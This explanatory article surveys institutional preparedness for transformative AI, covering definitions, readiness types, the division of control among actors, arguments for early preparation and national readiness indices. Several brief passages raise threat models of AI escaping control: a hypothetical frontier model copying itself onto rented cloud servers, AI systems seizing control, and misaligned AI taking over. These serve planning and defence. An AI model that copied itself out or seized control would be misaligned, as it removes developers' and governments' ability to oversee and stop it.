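# Institutional preparedness for transformative AI and who should coordinate it

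## What does it mean for institutions to be prepared for transformative AI?

Institutional preparedness for transformative AI is the extent to which governments, companies and other organisations already have the plans, powers, people and tools they would need to prevent, withstand and respond to the possible effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It draws on emergency planning, technology regulation and labour policy. It is also a problem of organisation, because the companies that build the most capable systems and the governments that would face an emergency each have only part of what preparation requires. The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, an expert group, argued in a May 2026 briefing paper that uncertainty about when such systems will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policy-makers should concentrate on preparing for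 them instead of predicting them.

### Transformative AI, AGI and frontier AI

"Transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky added three more concrete descriptions, any one of which would probably qualify:

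- AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
- AI that could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages in 2016;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

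Transformative AI is a high bar, and readers tend to underestimate it. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. For comparison, the industrial revolution raised the rate of economic growth for decades, whereas *AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that the internet barely affected gross domestic product.

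The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) describes the system itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) gives a typical definition of AGI as a system that can perform the broad majority of economically valuable cognitive tasks at or above the level of a skilled human, and can learn and work across different fields. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes how other definitions differ. OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", Google DeepMind's definition refers to "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft treats AGI as a point on the way to something else. Artificial superintelligence usually means a system that exceeds human ability in virtually every field. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, however, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, without implying superhuman ability.

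AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's examples include a system that greatly speeds up a few important sciences while remaining weak elsewhere, and one that makes mass surveillance cheap. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks by running code, browsing the web or operating other software.

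For a government deciding what to prepare for, defining transformative AI by its impact has several advantages over using a single technical milestone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that nobody can settle whether a system should count as AGI until some institution fixes a definition and a procedure for certifying it. A government that waited for AGI before acting would therefore be waiting for a contested ruling, and companies have large commercial reasons to announce the milestone early. Waiting could also mean acting too late. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology or persuasion may appear before AGI under any definition.

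Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three events that a single milestone combines: a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it; it is then used in products and workplaces; and it later measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these events can be long or short. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 could therefore both be right.

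Narayanan and Kapoor object to defining AI by its impact. They share the doubts about AGI as a milestone, but they argue that impact depends on how people deploy a system and how much power they give it, so nobody can determine it from the system on the day of release. This is a sound objection to using the definition to decide when to act, because observers can apply the definition only in retrospect. Governments can still use it to decide which changes would be large enough to need a plan. For timing, they need signs they can observe, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests several, such as the ability to automate much of research and development or to work without supervision over long periods. If impact depends partly on human choices, institutions also have reason to prepare to make those choices well.

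### What AI could do by 2026

The question is practical because frontier models already have some of the abilities that worry planners. At the end of 2025 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Sarma and colleagues describe this result as above the existing exponential trend. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that within a few weeks its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that were unknown to the people responsible for the software (Fortune, 2026). In June the US government ordered Anthropic's newest models closed to all foreign nationals because it considered them sensitive. Developers have released stronger models since. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, an essay in the magazine Noema, took the June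 order as evidence that AI capability is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern and absorb it.

### Three meanings of readiness

Officials and researchers use "AI readiness" for at least three different things, and a country can have one without the others.

Adoption readiness is the ability to put AI to good use, and it depends on the particular system as much as on the institution. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) studied two AI tools in a large public education system. One estimated young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs so that schools could refer children who needed help. The team collected data at a first school and built an early model within two months. Extending data collection to more schools took over six months more, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at many sites. Legara and colleagues drew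 five conditions for deployment from such cases: workable approvals and procedures, suitable data, qualified people to oversee the results, funding beyond the pilot phase, and legal clarity. They observe that a ministry or hospital may be generally "AI ready" and still lack what a specific system needs.

Preparedness for risk is the ability to prevent or contain harm from AI, including AI that the country neither built nor bought. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. This raises questions that a country can't answer by counting its programmers or data centres: who would detect the copying, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power would let it shut the computers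 down.

The third meaning is the ability to adapt to broad economic and social change, which may involve no accident or attack. This covers retraining, unemployment insurance, schooling, and a tax system that still works if income moves from wages to capital. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) describes three views of how AI could affect jobs: it could hollow them out, reshape them gradually or create new ones. Tawil argues that the case for starting now does not depend on knowing which view is correct. Governments may still have more time to adapt to these changes than to prepare for security threats. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour and education policy can respond to observed changes in the economy, while safety measures have to respond to what models can do, since a dangerous model can do damage before many people use it.

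In Marenia, an invented country, citizens have digital identities, the tax office answers most queries with an AI assistant, and nearly every civil servant has completed a course in using such tools. Ministries have clean data, clear procurement rules and multi-year budgets for maintenance. An assessment of AI adoption would rank Marenia near the top.

Now suppose that an AI agent starts breaking into Marenian water companies. Nobody in government can test the model behind the attack. A court can order a cloud company to hand over records, but no official can order it to suspend a customer's computing the same night. The data protection regulator receives incident reports by email and reads them only on weekdays. The emergency agency has rehearsed for floods but has never met the cloud companies. Marenia would score close to the bottom on preparedness for risk, and its success with adoption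 would make the attack more damaging, because more of its public services would fail together. The Federation of American Scientists likewise says that policies promoting adoption and competitiveness can also increase exposure to misuse and to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's direction and cannot readily be stopped.

It is still unclear whether Marenia has the third kind of readiness. Its unemployment insurance might cope well with a short recession but badly with the permanent loss of a profession, and this can't be judged from its digital services or its weak emergency powers.

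### Who controls what

Marenia's difficulties arise partly because control over AI is spread across organisations that seldom work together. The table lists the main actors, what each can do directly, and what it usually needs from others.

| Actor | What it controls | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Training, internal tests, the date and terms of release, withdrawal of models they host | Legal authority over other companies |
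| Cloud and chip companies | The hardware on which models train and run, customer accounts, rented servers | A clear view of what customers' models are doing |
| Deployers, such as banks, hospitals and public offices that use AI | Which systems a model can reach, and who checks its work | Detailed knowledge of the model's training and weaknesses |
| Ministries and regulators | Rules, licences, export controls, inspections and fines | Technical staff and early access to models |
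| AI security institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre known as CAISI until its renaming as CAISSI in 2026 | Government testing of frontier models, technical advice | Power to block a release |
| Emergency agencies | Crisis plans, exercises, coordination of essential services | Expertise in AI |
| Legislatures | Emergency powers, budgets, liability law | Speed |
| International bodies | Common standards, channels between governments | Power to compel states |
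| The public | Votes, consumer choices, reports of harm, household precautions | Information held by developers and governments |

The order of June 2026 shows how these forms of control work together. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department had the authority to order the suspension, and Anthropic had the technical means to carry it out. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Customers in other countries lost the service because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

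Control is also split across borders. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a government can cut off computing more easily when the machines are on its own territory. A country that rents its computing abroad may have excellent plans and still need a foreign company, or a foreign ministry, to carry them out. Preparation therefore needs a coordinator to assign tasks, settle conflicts between the actors and answer for whether the work gets done. None of the actors in the table holds that role automatically.

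### The stages of preparedness

Preparation has six stages: anticipate, prevent, detect, respond, recover and learn. Mengesha and colleagues class detection, verification, monitoring and the hardening of systems in use as standing functions, ongoing work that a government has reason to do before anything fails. They class containment, repair and restoration as triggered functions, which a government needs only after something has gone wrong. Triggered functions are easy to neglect because nobody notices they are missing in a year without incidents.

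The example of a model that turns out to be dangerously good at hacking shows which actors each stage needs. To anticipate such a model, AI security institutes and cyber agencies have to decide what to watch for and which results would call for action. Hacking is a sensible place to look because, as a World Economic Forum briefing paper of July 2026 argues, new frontier capabilities may become visible in cybersecurity before they show up in ordinary benchmarks. Legislatures also have work at this stage, because any emergency power officials may want later must already be in law.

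The developer is largely responsible for prevention, since it decides who gets the model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders access so that they could find and repair flaws first. Besides its main partners, Anthropic admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* reported that the company also discussed the model's abilities with US officials.

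The programme gave participating organisations more time. In a later update, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need tools of this strength, and said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for general release. A small hospital or water company outside the programme still depended on its software suppliers to issue fixes and on its own staff to install them. One developer's restraint also does not stop another from training a similar model.

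Suppose criminals obtain a model of comparable skill and use it to enter hospital networks in several countries. The hospitals, as deployers, are likely to see the first signs, but each sees only its own locked files. A national cyber agency has to recognise the separate reports as one attack, and an AI security institute has to work out whether a frontier model was used and what that model can do next.

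Many organizations must respond within hours. Hospitals disconnect affected machines, and the emergency agency moves patients to places that can treat them. The cloud company suspends the accounts running the attack, and a ministry needs the legal power to order this if the company delays. If the servers are abroad, the government needs a counterpart in that country whom it can reach at any hour. The public needs instructions from a source it trusts.

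Recovery falls mostly to organisations that had no say in the model's development. Hospitals rebuild their records from backups, if they kept any that the attackers could not reach, while software maintainers write patches and thousands of deployers install them. Some of these organisations will need public money. To learn from the attack, investigators need to be able to question the developer and the cloud company as well as the hospitals. An inquiry that questioned only the victims would recommend better backups without examining how the criminals obtained the model.

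## Why prepare before anyone knows what is coming?

Hospitals, cloud companies and ministries would have to pay for most of this preparation years before they knew whether they needed it. The argument for doing so is that advanced AI could change the world faster than institutions can react, and that the means of reacting take a long time to build. Some prominent sceptics of the first claim accept the second, so the two sides agree on more measures than one would expect from their forecasts.

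### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that the discoveries, inventions and wars of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and a government would have tested an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

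The danger comes from technology speeding up when people cannot think ten times faster and institutions keep to fixed schedules. For example, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If human thought and elections sped up along with technology, the same history would simply take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this mismatch to living through a century of normal technological progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

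MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something like this because AI's contribution to research is growing much faster than the human contribution. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Since 2010, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. Together these increase effective training more than tenfold a year. Techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, may add another factor of three. Companies can also run a growing number of models, and with this included, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as humans this year, it would do 20% as much next year and four times as much the year after.

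They call the resulting surge an intelligence explosion. They think it will more likely than not happen this century, and say it may well begin within a decade.

The forecast has weak points. The trends may not last, and the figure for techniques applied after training is an informal estimate from Anthropic. Twenty times as much AI labour would also produce less than twenty times as much useful research, since laboratories still have to grow cells and wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this, expecting mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and particle physics and drug development much less. They also argue that AI could overtake all human researchers even if improvement slowed to half its current rate.

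### What can wait for better AI

Faster research would raise several problems at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list includes AI systems that seize control, people who use AI to seize power, new weapons, mass persuasion, the legal status of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Solving one can make another worse. For example, merging all AGI development into a single project could ease the competitive pressure to neglect safety but give whoever ran it enormous power.

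Some people who expect superintelligence think alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, is the only one of these problems that needs work now. They argue that people could ask an aligned AI to solve the rest, and that a misaligned AI would take over, so the rest would no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some tasks. For instance, searching for new drugs by hand will matter little once AI can search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology yet, beyond having a few people who understand it.

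Leaving a problem to future AI fails when the problem arrives before the AI that could solve it. AI that can flood a country with persuasive falsehoods may exist before AI that can help govern such tools. A faction could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a state, and a more capable system built later could not reverse the coup, because the faction would control that system too.

Waiting also fails when the chance to act expires. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives serve for years, so the people in charge at the critical moment may already hold their posts. Early rules tend to last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by about 2027. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer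 a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them, but once one side has won, it has no incentive to share.

Marsh gives a more tangible example in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI training, each would need to know where the other's AI chips were. Every year of delay adds chips to find, and China is building up its own chip supply chain. A registry of who owns AI chips and where they are would therefore be easier to start now than during a crisis.

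Under the name of AGI preparedness, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose measures that would help with many of these problems together:

- governments change the rules that stop civil servants in sensitive posts from using the strongest models;
- developers settle in advance how a model should behave in rare, high-stakes cases, such as a president's order that may break the constitution;
- experts agree on a signal that an intelligence explosion has begun, for instance the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers;
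- governments keep data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and hire technical staff faster;
- researchers start work on the law of digital minds and of space.

Some of the proposals in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" are much easier to act on than others. A ministry could change its rules on using AI this year, but giving more power to responsible leaders is harder because rivals will disagree about who those leaders are. The paper also suggests that starting the intelligence explosion sooner could make its peak less abrupt, though this would leave institutions less time to carry out the other proposals.

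### Why waiting for certainty may take too long

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reach a similar conclusion from a less specific forecast. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, they advise governments to avoid overregulation for now, while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They give four premises:

- there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years;
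- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them;
- a technology with major civilian and military uses will need some government oversight;
- building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Someone could accept the other three and still choose to wait, because a government that learns more before it acts usually makes fewer mistakes. But waiting is safe only if the government can build a response between a clear warning and the moment the response is needed. Suppose that Marenia, the invented country with excellent digital services and nobody who can test a model, needs three years to recruit and vet a testing team, and that the danger becomes undeniable eighteen months before the first serious attack. If Marenia waits for proof, its team won't be ready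 until eighteen months after the attack.

Winter and Bullock support this premise with examples more than with measured lead times. Private employers can pay AI experts many times a government salary. The US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Institutions also tend to recognise exponential growth late. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. These examples make long delays plausible, but they don't show whether a particular task takes six months or six years. A government with a suitable law can demand reports from developers fairly quickly, but finding people who can interpret them is likely to take longer.

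A shorter online version of the essay adds the premise that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Winter and Bullock need a premise like this to argue against strict rules today, but not to argue for building capacity, since someone who expects disaster has at least as much reason to want competent government testers.

The World Economic Forum's council on AGI applies the same reasoning in its May 2026 paper, which recommends scenario planning, governance based on evidence, and no-regret measures, which help in many possible futures and do little harm in the rest. Expert panels described in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) also converged on no-regret measures, because officials can adopt them without being confident about when AGI will arrive. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* gives a wide range for that arrival,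 plausibly between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, but still recommends that the President of the European Commission order a report on preparedness.

The slogan "preparation, not prediction" is useful but slightly misleading, because choosing what to prepare for requires some prediction. A government that prepares for AI-assisted hacking before it prepares for digital minds has predicted which will matter first. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that their own strategy depends on predictions, though it needs fewer of them than detailed regulation would.

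### When slow institutions help and when they hurt

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also start from the slowness of institutions but reach a different forecast. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. However, they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

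Kapoor and colleagues group people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take the potential seriously but neglect the obstacles. People who defend existing professions and procedures as fixed take the obstacles seriously but neglect the potential. Kapoor and colleagues want more work from people who take both seriously, and have founded a research organisation, STABL, to do it.

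Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should start with this delay, and they want to know how regulators could make testing faster, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

They also question the evidence that AI is close to improving itself without human help. Most tests of this ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has advanced rapidly on those tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly because the result may not hold for the next generation of agents.

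Slow institutions delay many of AI's benefits, and probably much of its effect on jobs, but they also make attacks more damaging. A new drug cannot reach patients until a regulator approves it. A criminal who uses a model to find software flaws needs nobody's approval, and if a hospital takes six weeks to install a fix, the criminal has six weeks to attack. This makes Kapoor and colleagues' forecast more persuasive for medicine and employment, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's warning more persuasive for security.

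Both positions imply much of the same work for governments. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to hire better and use AI more, and Winter and Bullock want them to recruit more experts and gather more information. All of them want better evidence about AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse also call for institutions that can cope with problems nobody has yet imagined, which is close to what Kapoor and colleagues mean by resilience. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say resilience should help with diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes.

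Writers on AI preparedness disagree about which defences deserve most effort. Winter and Bullock want governments to help developers protect model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model, from theft. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they emphasise defences that work even against attackers who have them. They consider resilience the most neglected part of today's defences. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but criticise people who treat slower AI progress as the main way to keep society safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse list slowing the intelligence explosion as a promising measure, and Marsh hopes the United States and China will agree to do so.

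### Three objections to preparing early

Rules written early may target the wrong harms. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can still change its course, but they don't know which harms to prevent. Once the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

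Winter and Bullock give examples of legislation that new technology made outdated. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 tried to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The full cost was higher, but the release still shows how quickly a fixed threshold can go out of date.

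One answer is to build the ability to make rules before making most of the rules. A legislature can leave technical definitions to an agency that updates them. It can also use if-then commitments, which take effect only when a model reaches a set capability. These measures help, but someone still has to choose the capability that triggers the commitment, and an agency that sets definitions is less directly accountable to voters than a legislature is. A testing team may also have trained for cyberattacks when the real danger comes from biology, though it can change its focus much faster than Congress can amend a statute.

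Preparation also takes money and attention that governments could devote to present problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. They add that much of the preparation costs little if the danger never comes. An if-then commitment, for instance, requires little beyond designing it and running the tests until something triggers it. Some other measures also take little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months.

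Winter and Bullock go further and say that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit. They argue that even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the cost of a measure many times over. Even so, preparing now is worthwhile only if it costs less than the damage it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the need arises before a later effort could be ready. Suppose that Marenia's testing team would prevent €2 billion of damage and that this chance is 5%. The expected saving is €100 million, so the team is worth having at its cost of €30 million but would not be at €150 million.

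Marsh advises governments to begin with measures that need a long lead time, since others can wait. This is more useful than arguing from the size of the stakes. If the stakes are as large as those of the industrial revolution, they justify almost any spending on any project with some chance of helping, so they don't help a minister choose between projects. Expertise may also be a tighter limit than money. If Marenia has eight people who understand frontier models, it cannot assign them to every possible risk.

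The third objection is that governments can abuse powers created for emergencies. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave a major expansion of emergency laws, such as the US Defense Production Act, off their list. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company for lawful positions in a contract negotiation. They also point out that a government might need these powers in a real emergency, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model.

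As safeguards, they propose oversight of agencies by elected bodies and a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. Marsh considers whether even hiring experts could do harm, since a more capable executive might more easily take control of the AI industry. Marsh judges this a minor drawback because the United States remains fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret. That judgement may not hold in countries with weaker courts and legislatures.

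### Which measures hold up

The table compares six kinds of measure against these objections.

| Measure | If AI develops in an unexpected way | Main cost | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and model testing | Staff can move to new risks | Salaries and scarce experts | Low, because testers cannot compel anyone |
| Confidential reports from developers | An agency can update who reports and what | A little work for a few companies | Low to moderate, if demands grow or secrets leak |
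| Protection for whistleblowers | Works for many kinds of danger | Some unfounded lawsuits | Low, though some may use it to take trade secrets |
| Resilience, such as backups, faster repairs and crisis exercises | Also helps with ordinary failures | Money and time in thousands of organisations | Very low |
| Detailed rules for systems that do not exist yet | May quickly become obsolete | Falls on companies and their customers | Moderate |
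| Emergency powers over models and computing | Depends on how the law defines an emergency | Small until someone uses them | High |

Hiring technical staff, requiring reporting, protecting whistleblowers and building resilience are justified despite all three objections, provided governments limit the reporting duties and set priorities for their experts. Of these, resilience costs the most but depends least on any forecast about AI. Detailed rules for future systems usually fail the Collingridge test.

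Emergency powers are harder to judge. A government that adopted only the safer measures would still be unable, like Marenia, to order a cloud company to cut off an attacker overnight. The risk of abuse is a reason to write such a power narrowly, with a defined trigger, a short time limit and review by a court. It is also a reason to write it early, because people agree to limits more readily before they know who will benefit from removing them, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue about power in general.

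## How is a country's readiness measured, and what do the measurements show?

A government choosing among these measures first needs to know which of them it already has. Most published assessments are indices, which combine dozens of statistics about a country into one score. The two best-known indices mainly measure how well a country can use AI and adjust to its economic effects. Assessments of preparedness for AI's risks are newer, cover fewer countries and show larger gaps.

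### How an index is built

Many researchers who build an index follow a ten-step guide from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They start with a theory of what readiness consists of and divide readiness into dimensions, such as infrastructure or law. For each dimension they choose indicators, which are facts that somebody can count or rate. They then fill gaps in the data, put the indicators on a common scale, decide how much weight to give each, combine them, and test whether different choices would change the results. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) used this guide to compare how 31 countries and territories would cope if AI systems turned out to be sentient.

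The International Monetary Fund (IMF) sets out the arithmetic in a methods note, the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. It converts each indicator to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose a country has 80 internet users per 100 inhabitants, and the figures across all countries range from 20 to 100. Its score for that indicator is (80 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.75. The IMF averages the indicator scores within each dimension and then averages the four dimensions.

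Scores of this kind are relative. The leading country gets 1 on an indicator even if it is badly prepared, and when the leader improves, every other country's score falls even if nothing in those countries has changed. Averaging can also hide a weakness in one dimension. If Marenia scored 0.9 on three dimensions and 0.1 on the fourth, its total would be 0.70, slightly above the average for advanced economies on the IMF's index.

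### The two main indices of AI use

The IMF's index covers 174 economies as of 2023 and has four dimensions. The first, digital infrastructure, includes broadband subscriptions, secure internet servers, fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service. The second, human capital and labour market policy, includes schooling, science graduates, retraining and the share of people with social protection. The third, innovation and economic integration, includes research spending, patents and tariffs. The fourth, regulation and ethics, is based on ratings of how well the law adapts to digital business and how effective the government is.

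Singapore, the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands have the highest scores, according to Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*. Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*, reports average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. Vota sees the gap as a warning to aid workers who debate which chatbot to use in places that lack the infrastructure to keep one running.

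Some of the labour indicators relate to a country's ability to adapt to economic change, but people can disagree about what counts as good preparation. The IMF gives higher scores to countries where individual firms set wages, because such firms can pay more for scarce skills. It acknowledges that central bargaining could instead help retrain workers in their existing jobs and protect their rights. A country with strong unions may therefore lose points for an institution that would help it adapt.

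None of the indicators in the IMF's index covers testing frontier models or the power to stop one. The IMF says the index is about adoption, and it advises against using the results to rank countries because many of the inputs are surveys of people's perceptions. It also calculates a dimension's score even when only a quarter of the variables are available. Researchers at the World Bank suggest comparing countries with similar resources instead of ranking them all. They point out that a country ranked 80th may learn little from Singapore and a great deal from a similar country that does better than expected.

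The Government AI Readiness Index covers more countries and includes more about government itself. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) assessed 195 countries for the 2025 edition, which the consultancy Oxford Insights still listed as its latest in late October 2026. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars:

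- policy capacity, which covers a national plan for AI, the resources behind it and international cooperation;
- governance, meaning principles and rules that protect people's rights;
- AI infrastructure, such as computing power and usable data;
- public sector adoption, from first trials to use across government;
- development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry, research and skilled workers;
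- resilience, which covers the social, economic and environmental effects of AI as well as new risks to national security.

The United States ranks first, followed by France, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea, Germany, Singapore, China, Australia and Norway.

Year-to-year changes in rank are hard to interpret. China rose from 23rd to 8th, and Iida and colleagues attribute this to growing evidence of its abilities. They think its true position is higher still, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. However, the method changed in the same year, so part of China's rise may come from that change. UCLA's *Data Critique* describes the 2024 edition as an equally weighted average of three pillars, built from 40 indicators.

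Oxford Insights also had to correct the 2025 results. In December 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines had climbed to 49th, with China sixth and South Korea eighth. In the corrected version of January 2026, the Philippines is 43rd, a rise of thirteen places instead of seven, while China is eighth and South Korea is fifth.

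### One country, several ranks

A country's rank also depends on how much weight each pillar gets. A simple average of the six published pillar scores does not produce the published ranking, so Oxford Insights must combine them in some other way. The table uses the corrected scores to show how five countries would rank under other weights.

| Country | Published rank | All six pillars equal | Resilience counts for half, the others for a tenth each | Resilience only |
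|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 6 | 15 | 25 |
| China | 8 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Denmark | 11 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Denmark and the Netherlands almost tie when the six pillars count equally, with 80.0 and 79.9 points. The Netherlands scores better on infrastructure, public sector adoption and the AI industry, but Denmark scores 90.0 on resilience and the Netherlands only 66.6. If resilience counts for half the total and the other five pillars for a tenth each, Denmark gets 84.0 points and the Netherlands 74.6. With these weights, eleven countries that were behind the Netherlands in the published ranking move ahead of it.

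No set of weights is correct for every purpose. A company deciding where to sell AI services has good reason to care most about infrastructure and adoption, while an emergency planner would care more about resilience. Some index builders state their weights. Rost, for example, gives 20% each to policy and to the readiness of professions such as medicine and law, and 15% to each of four other categories.

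The Oxford index would not measure crisis preparedness even if it gave resilience more weight, because its resilience pillar combines security risks with jobs and the environment. Like Marenia, the United Arab Emirates scores high on public sector adoption (97.3, second in the world) but much lower on resilience (43.2). Ethiopia scores higher on resilience (49.1), but few planners would conclude that it could handle an AI-driven cyberattack better than the Emirates could.

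### Measuring a society's ability to withstand harm

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) starts from particular dangers instead of general readiness. It adds to the tests developers run before release, because those tests show what a model can do, but the harm it causes also depends on the society that uses it. A model that can write malicious software is more dangerous where hospitals run old systems and nobody answers the national emergency line at night.

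The framework borrows three categories from disaster planning. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity means the people and systems that respond in the immediate aftermath of a shock. Adaptive capacity means the policies that reduce a risk, or prepare for it, over years. Gandhi and colleagues suggest indicators for two kinds of attack that AI might assist, including these:

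| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Use of the internet and online banking; share of businesses that have suffered attacks | Hospital beds per person; population density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | National incident response; number of security professionals; how quickly organisations install patches | Health emergency plans; stocks of medicines; training for ambulance crews and hospital staff |
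| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards for essential services; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; AI tools for detecting outbreaks |

General conditions such as income, tax revenue and the impartiality of officials count towards vulnerability to both.

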